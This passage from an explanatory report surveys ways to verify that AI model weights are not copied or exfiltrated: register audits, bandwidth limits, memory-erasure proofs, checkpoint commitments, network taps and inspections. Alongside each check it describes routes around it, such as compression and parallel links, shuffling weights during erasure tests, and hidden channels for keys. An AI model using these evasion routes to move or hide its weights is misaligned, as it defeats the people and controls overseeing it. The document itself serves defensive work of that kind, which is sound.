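An auditor can find entries missing from the register of copies only by comparing it with records that other people or systems produced for unrelated purposes.

| Record to compare | What a mismatch could reveal | A copy it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scan of storage accounts for large files | An unregistered checkpoint or merged adapter | A file on an unplugged drive or in an encrypted archive |
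| Key service's log of decryptions | An unregistered machine that opened the weights | A copy that nobody ever encrypted |
| Backup catalogues | Snapshots that still contain a "deleted" model | A backup an employee made with other software |
| Disposal records, checked against drive purchases | A drive that left service without being destroyed | A copy someone made before the drive's destruction |

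The auditor also needs to know which accounts to scan. If the developer supplies the list, it may leave out an account it has forgotten. The auditor can check the list against cloud providers' invoices, because providers still bill for forgotten accounts. An administrator may also be able to edit the logs. The developer can reduce this risk by sending the auditor a hash of each day's log, which would no longer match if the log were changed later.

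Comparing two lists can also give a rough estimate of how many copies are missing from both. Suppose the register lists 60 copies and an independent scan finds 50, of which 40 are on the register. Together the lists contain 70 copies. The scan found two-thirds of the registered copies. If it also found two-thirds of all copies, the total is 50 ÷ (2/3) = 75, and five are on neither list. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake.

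The estimate assumes that the scan is as likely to find an unregistered copy as a registered one. That may be roughly true of forgotten files on the company's network. But the drive in the cupboard can't appear on either list, so the estimate of five doesn't include it.

### Correctness and completeness in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert material from civilian nuclear programmes to weapons. It distinguishes between the correctness of a country's declaration (the declared material is what and where the country says it is) and its completeness (there is no undeclared material).

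Iraq showed that inspecting declared nuclear material is not enough to rule out a secret weapons programme. In the 1980s the IAEA regularly inspected the material Iraq had declared and found it in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme, part of it at a site they had been visiting. The IAEA later gained broader powers in countries that accept them, including access to more locations and the right to take swabs that can pick up tiny particles of uranium.

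An auditor can fairly easily check whether the register's entries for model weights are correct by picking 20 and confirming that each file is there and that the listed key opens it. But all 20 can be correct even if the register omits ten other copies.

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage here because nobody can duplicate plutonium. They can calculate how much is missing:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

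If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg, ships 30 kg and ends with 82 kg, then 8 kg is missing. The IAEA treats roughly 8 kg as enough that it can't rule out someone making a bomb. Real plants also have measurement errors, but a large loss stands out.

The formula doesn't work for weights, because copying them leaves the original in place and the result is zero even if an engineer has secretly made a duplicate. Copying a model takes only a drive and a few hours at most, whereas making more plutonium takes a reactor and a chemical plant, both of which leave traces that inspectors can look for.

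The comparison works better for hardware. A company that has bought 10,000 drives, has 9,300 in use or in stock, and has destroyed 680 must explain what happened to the other 20. At 15 TB each, those 20 drives could hold 300 copies of a 1 TB model. This check would catch a case like Morgan Stanley's missing servers, but not a drive that an employee bought in a shop.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

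An outsider can also check how quickly data can leave the network that holds the weights. The shortest time in which a thief could send out a model is:

time = size in bits ÷ combined speed of all links

A 1 TB model is 8 trillion bits, so sending it takes about 22 hours at 100 Mbit/s and about 93 days at 1 Mbit/s. A thief can shorten this by compressing the model or using several links at once. The table assumes that the full model uses 8 bits per weight. Its last row uses RAND's cautious assumption that the effective size is a tenth of the size in memory.

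| What leaves | One link at 100 Mbit/s | One link at 1 Mbit/s | Ten links at 1 Mbit/s each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, 1 TB | 22 hours | 93 days | 9.3 days |
| 4-bit version, 0.5 TB | 11 hours | 46 days | 4.6 days |
| Effective size, 100 GB | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 22 hours |

Reducing the limit from 100 to 1 Mbit/s makes the theft a hundred times slower, but compression and ten parallel links together cancel out the slowdown. A limit therefore has to apply to all routes combined, and an auditor should ask for the combined limit.

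The limit also has to leave room for customers' answers. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) note in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that a streaming service typically wraps every token in about 200 bytes of formatting. A service producing a million tokens per second would send out 200 MB per second, enough to carry 1 TB of stolen weights in 83 minutes. If a machine outside the protected network added the formatting, the protected servers would need to send only about 4 bytes per token, and stealing 1 TB at that rate would take almost three days.

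When Anthropic activated stricter security measures in May 2025, it said it had put preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth from the environments that hold its weights. It expected to eventually make the limits low enough that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for a thief who had compromised much of the company's systems. It also said the work had forced it to understand how data left its internal systems, which should help with finding stray copies. The announcement gave no figure for the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

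An auditor with permission could test such a limit by trying to send out a large file of random numbers and checking whether the equipment slows the transfer and raises an alarm. A successful test shows that the limit currently works on that route, but it provides no information about copies that left before the limit existed or copies inside the network.

It also doesn't cover drives. A 1 TB memory card is about the size of a fingernail, and someone who carries one out of the building in ten minutes moves data at 13 Gbit/s, more than a hundred times as fast as the 100 Mbit/s link. Searching people at the door can help, but is a separate measure.

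### How a device can prove that it has erased its memory

A proof of erasure is the closest thing to a direct demonstration that a copy is absent, although it covers only one device or group of devices at a time. Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, proposed the method for small devices such as wireless sensors. In its simplest form it has three steps:

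1. The verifier sends the device as many random bits as the device has writable memory.
2. The device stores them, overwriting everything else.
3. The device sends them back, and the verifier compares them with the original.

The device can't compress random data, so it can return all the bits only if it used all its memory to store them, leaving no room for anything else.

Sending everything back is slow, so the device could instead return a short checksum. An ordinary hash would not be safe, because the device could calculate it as the bits arrived and discard them immediately. Perito and Tsudik use a checksum with a secret key, which is the last part of the random data. The device can't begin the calculation until it has received everything, so it has to store the data. On a sensor with 644 KB of memory, sending the data took about 59 seconds, and calculating the checksum took between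 28 and 95 seconds.

The proof works only if the verifier knows exactly how much memory the device has and nobody has modified its hardware. The device also needs a small program in read-only memory to carry out the steps, and it must be unable to get help from another machine during the test.

A second machine could defeat the basic method by storing the random data and supplying the answers. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) showed that the device doesn't have to be completely isolated. Its protocols are secure as long as communication with the second machine is slow enough, so the verifier has to measure how quickly the device answers.

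### Memory checks on AI servers

samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes early tests of this approach by the engineering company Amodo Design. Sending enough random data to fill a whole rack of AI servers, about 500 TB, would take two to three hours over a 400 Gbit/s link. The team therefore used the protocol by Bursuc and colleagues, in which the device generates the data itself from a short seed. Each number depends on earlier ones, so a device that has discarded a number must repeat a long calculation to recover it.

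The verifier then asks for numbers from random locations and allows about 1 millisecond for each answer. In the team's tests, the processor could calculate about 40,900 hashes in that time. Replacing a missing number would take at least 65,536 hashes, so a cheating device would answer too late.

The full test wasn't run on a large AI system. Based on smaller tests, wiping the working memory of one compute tray in Nvidia's GB200 system would take an estimated 43 minutes. Including the tray's 15 TB of storage could take more than 24 hours, because the tested SSD slowed to about 160 MB per second when writing large amounts. The verifier has to test all connected devices at the same time. Otherwise, the operator could move the weights to a second device while wiping the first, then move them back.

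Random checks are good at finding something as large as a model. If the operator kept a 1 TB model on a 15 TB storage system, one location in 15 would lack the right number. The chance of catching this with 100 random checks is 1 − (14/15)¹⁰⁰, or about 99.9 percent.

The assumption about known capacity is harder to meet for SSDs, because the random data may not overwrite their hidden extra flash, which could hold most of the model. Some ordinary memory also can't be wiped because the operating system and drivers are using it, but samdorey expects a minimal Linux to keep this below about 1 GB.

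*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 MIRI working paper by Cankaya, describes a system for verifying an AI treaty between rival countries. An optional part of the system would use response time to tell which machine is holding the data. A server can read its own memory in roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching the same data from another server over a fast network adds one to two microseconds. Carefully tuned equipment should be able to measure the difference, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that can distinguish one server's memory from another's across a network.

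*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) defines success as a moment during the test when the device's entire writable memory matches the verifier's data. The operator could reload the weights from somewhere else afterward, so the method is most useful when a device is about to leave the developer's control, or when an outside evaluator has finished with a model and wants to prove that its servers no longer hold it. The method would not detect copies on devices outside the test.

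### Commitments to training checkpoints

Other proposals try to verify what computers have done. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes a way for governments to check whether anyone has trained a large AI model in violation of agreed rules:

1. At random times, software built into each AI chip copies the part of the model in its memory and records a hash of it.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which includes the data, settings and regular checkpoints, and gives the inspectors hashes of it.
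3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and collect the recorded hashes.
4. On computers that both sides trust, they repeat short pieces of the training to check that the transcript could have produced the recorded weights.
5. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

The hashes commit the developer to particular weights without revealing them. If the developer later substituted a different file, its hash would not match. The fourth step is the least certain because researchers had already found ways to fool earlier methods for checking training transcripts, and Shavit leaves finding a reliable method as an open problem.

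Random inspection works well for large training runs because they use so many chips. For an owner of 100,000 chips, Shavit calculates that about 60 inspections a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a run of roughly 10²⁶ calculations. A single copy of a model's weights is much harder to find. If it is on one of 100,000 drives, inspecting 60 of them gives a 0.06 percent chance of finding it, and a 90 percent chance would require inspecting 90,000.

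Shavit writes that once a model exists, its weights may "be copied undetectably", and treats preventing their spread as a separate problem. The paper doesn't claim that the system would find copies. The chips record what they hold while they are working, so they wouldn't record a checkpoint that is only stored on a disk.

Commitments could still help an auditor check deletions. If the developer in the earlier example had committed to all 4,320 checkpoints and its register listed 33, the auditor could ask for evidence that the developer had deleted the other 4,287. If an unknown file turned up on an old server, its hash might show which checkpoint it was. But a commitment is equally valid whether the developer has no copies of the checkpoint or fifty, and a compressed version would have a different hash.

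Cankaya suggests a treaty rule requiring developers to commit to every checkpoint, and the training data that led to it, with at least one independent body. This would make the list of declared checkpoints more reliable, because developers would have to report during training as well as afterwards. Inspectors would still need other evidence of how many copies of each checkpoint existed.

### Network taps

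Newer proposals would monitor the cables instead of relying on chips to record their own activity. Cankaya argues that rival countries are unlikely to trust each other's processors, including any TEEs in them. Cankaya and colleagues' design would put a device on every data connection between a data centre and the outside world.

The device hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A simple optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre, gives the developer an identical copy of those hashes, so the developer can check that the device sends nothing else. The developer stores the original traffic. Later, the verifier picks some hashes and asks the developer to supply the matching data to a closed facility, where computers repeat the declared work and check that it produces the same output.

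Somebody could also hide information in the timing of messages or in unused parts of their headers, so the device changes the timing and overwrites those parts with random numbers that both sides helped generate.

Network taps could reveal weights leaving a data centre, including copies sent to the developer's other data centres. At 200 MB per second, a data centre sends about 518 TB in 30 days, so a 1 TB model would make up 0.19 percent of the traffic. A verifier who checked 3,000 equal-sized pieces of that traffic at random would have about a 99.7 percent chance of picking at least one piece of the model. The developer would then have to explain why its declared work had produced that data.

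The design covers only traffic that crosses the boundary after somebody installs the taps. Copying weights from one server to another inside the data centre may produce no outside traffic. Cankaya and colleagues also exclude undeclared computers and assume that guards or sensors will detect any secret connection. The device doesn't exist yet, but they estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

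An operator might try to bypass the taps with radio signals or small changes in power use. Cankaya thinks keeping such hidden channels below a few kilobits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At 1 kbit/s, sending 1 TB would take about 250 years, but sending the 32-byte key to a stolen encrypted copy would take a quarter of a second.

### Interviews, whistleblowers and unannounced inspections

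People may know about copies that no log or scan would reveal. An auditor can interview engineers separately and ask questions such as where they loaded the weights during the last serious outage and what happened to the files afterwards. The auditor can then compare the answers with the key service's log. An honest engineer may remember a forgotten copy, and two people who are hiding one may give inconsistent accounts.

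Whistleblowers matter most when the company is hiding something. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret nuclear site at Natanz, which inspectors could not have found by checking Iran's declared material. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law, but it is unclear whether it would protect one who reports an unlisted backup of the weights.

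The chance that someone reports a hidden copy depends heavily on how many people know about it. If 20 people know and each has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 64 percent. The chance falls to 5 percent if only one person knows, and to zero if everyone has forgotten the copy.

Unannounced inspections make it harder to prepare a false picture, but a developer can hide data much faster than a nuclear plant can hide equipment. Moving a 1 TB model to another server over a 400 Gbit/s link takes 20 seconds in principle. As soon as inspectors arrived, they would therefore have to prevent transfers and deletions, perhaps by disconnecting parts of the network. A developer with paying customers would resist this, so inspections would probably cover only a few systems at a time.

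Cankaya's system is designed for an adversary who wants to cheat without being caught. Cheating isn't worthwhile for such an adversary if the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught is greater than the expected gain. Inspections can therefore deter a developer from deliberately hiding a copy even if they would often miss it. They don't deter accidents such as forgotten files, although the prospect of an inspection may persuade a company to search its own systems first.

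The table matches the methods to the kinds of copy they are most likely to find.

| Kind of copy | Most useful methods | When they would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten checkpoint in company storage | Storage scan, checkpoint commitments | The storage account isn't on the auditor's list |
| Old snapshot or backup | Backup catalogue | Someone made the backup outside the usual system |
| Merged or compressed version | Scan that compares weight values, interviews | The file is encrypted or deliberately disguised |
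| Replica sent to another data centre | Network taps, provider's invoices | The transfer happened before the taps, and another company pays for the storage |
| Weights in the memory of a server being returned | Proof of erasure | The operator moves the weights to a device outside the test |
| Leftover data on a retired drive | Disposal and purchase records | The records wrongly state that someone destroyed the drive |
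| Copy on an employee's own drive | Searches at the door, interviews, whistleblowers | The copy left earlier, and nobody who knows about it speaks |
| Copy already in a thief's hands | Past traffic and access logs | The thief used a route that nobody was recording |
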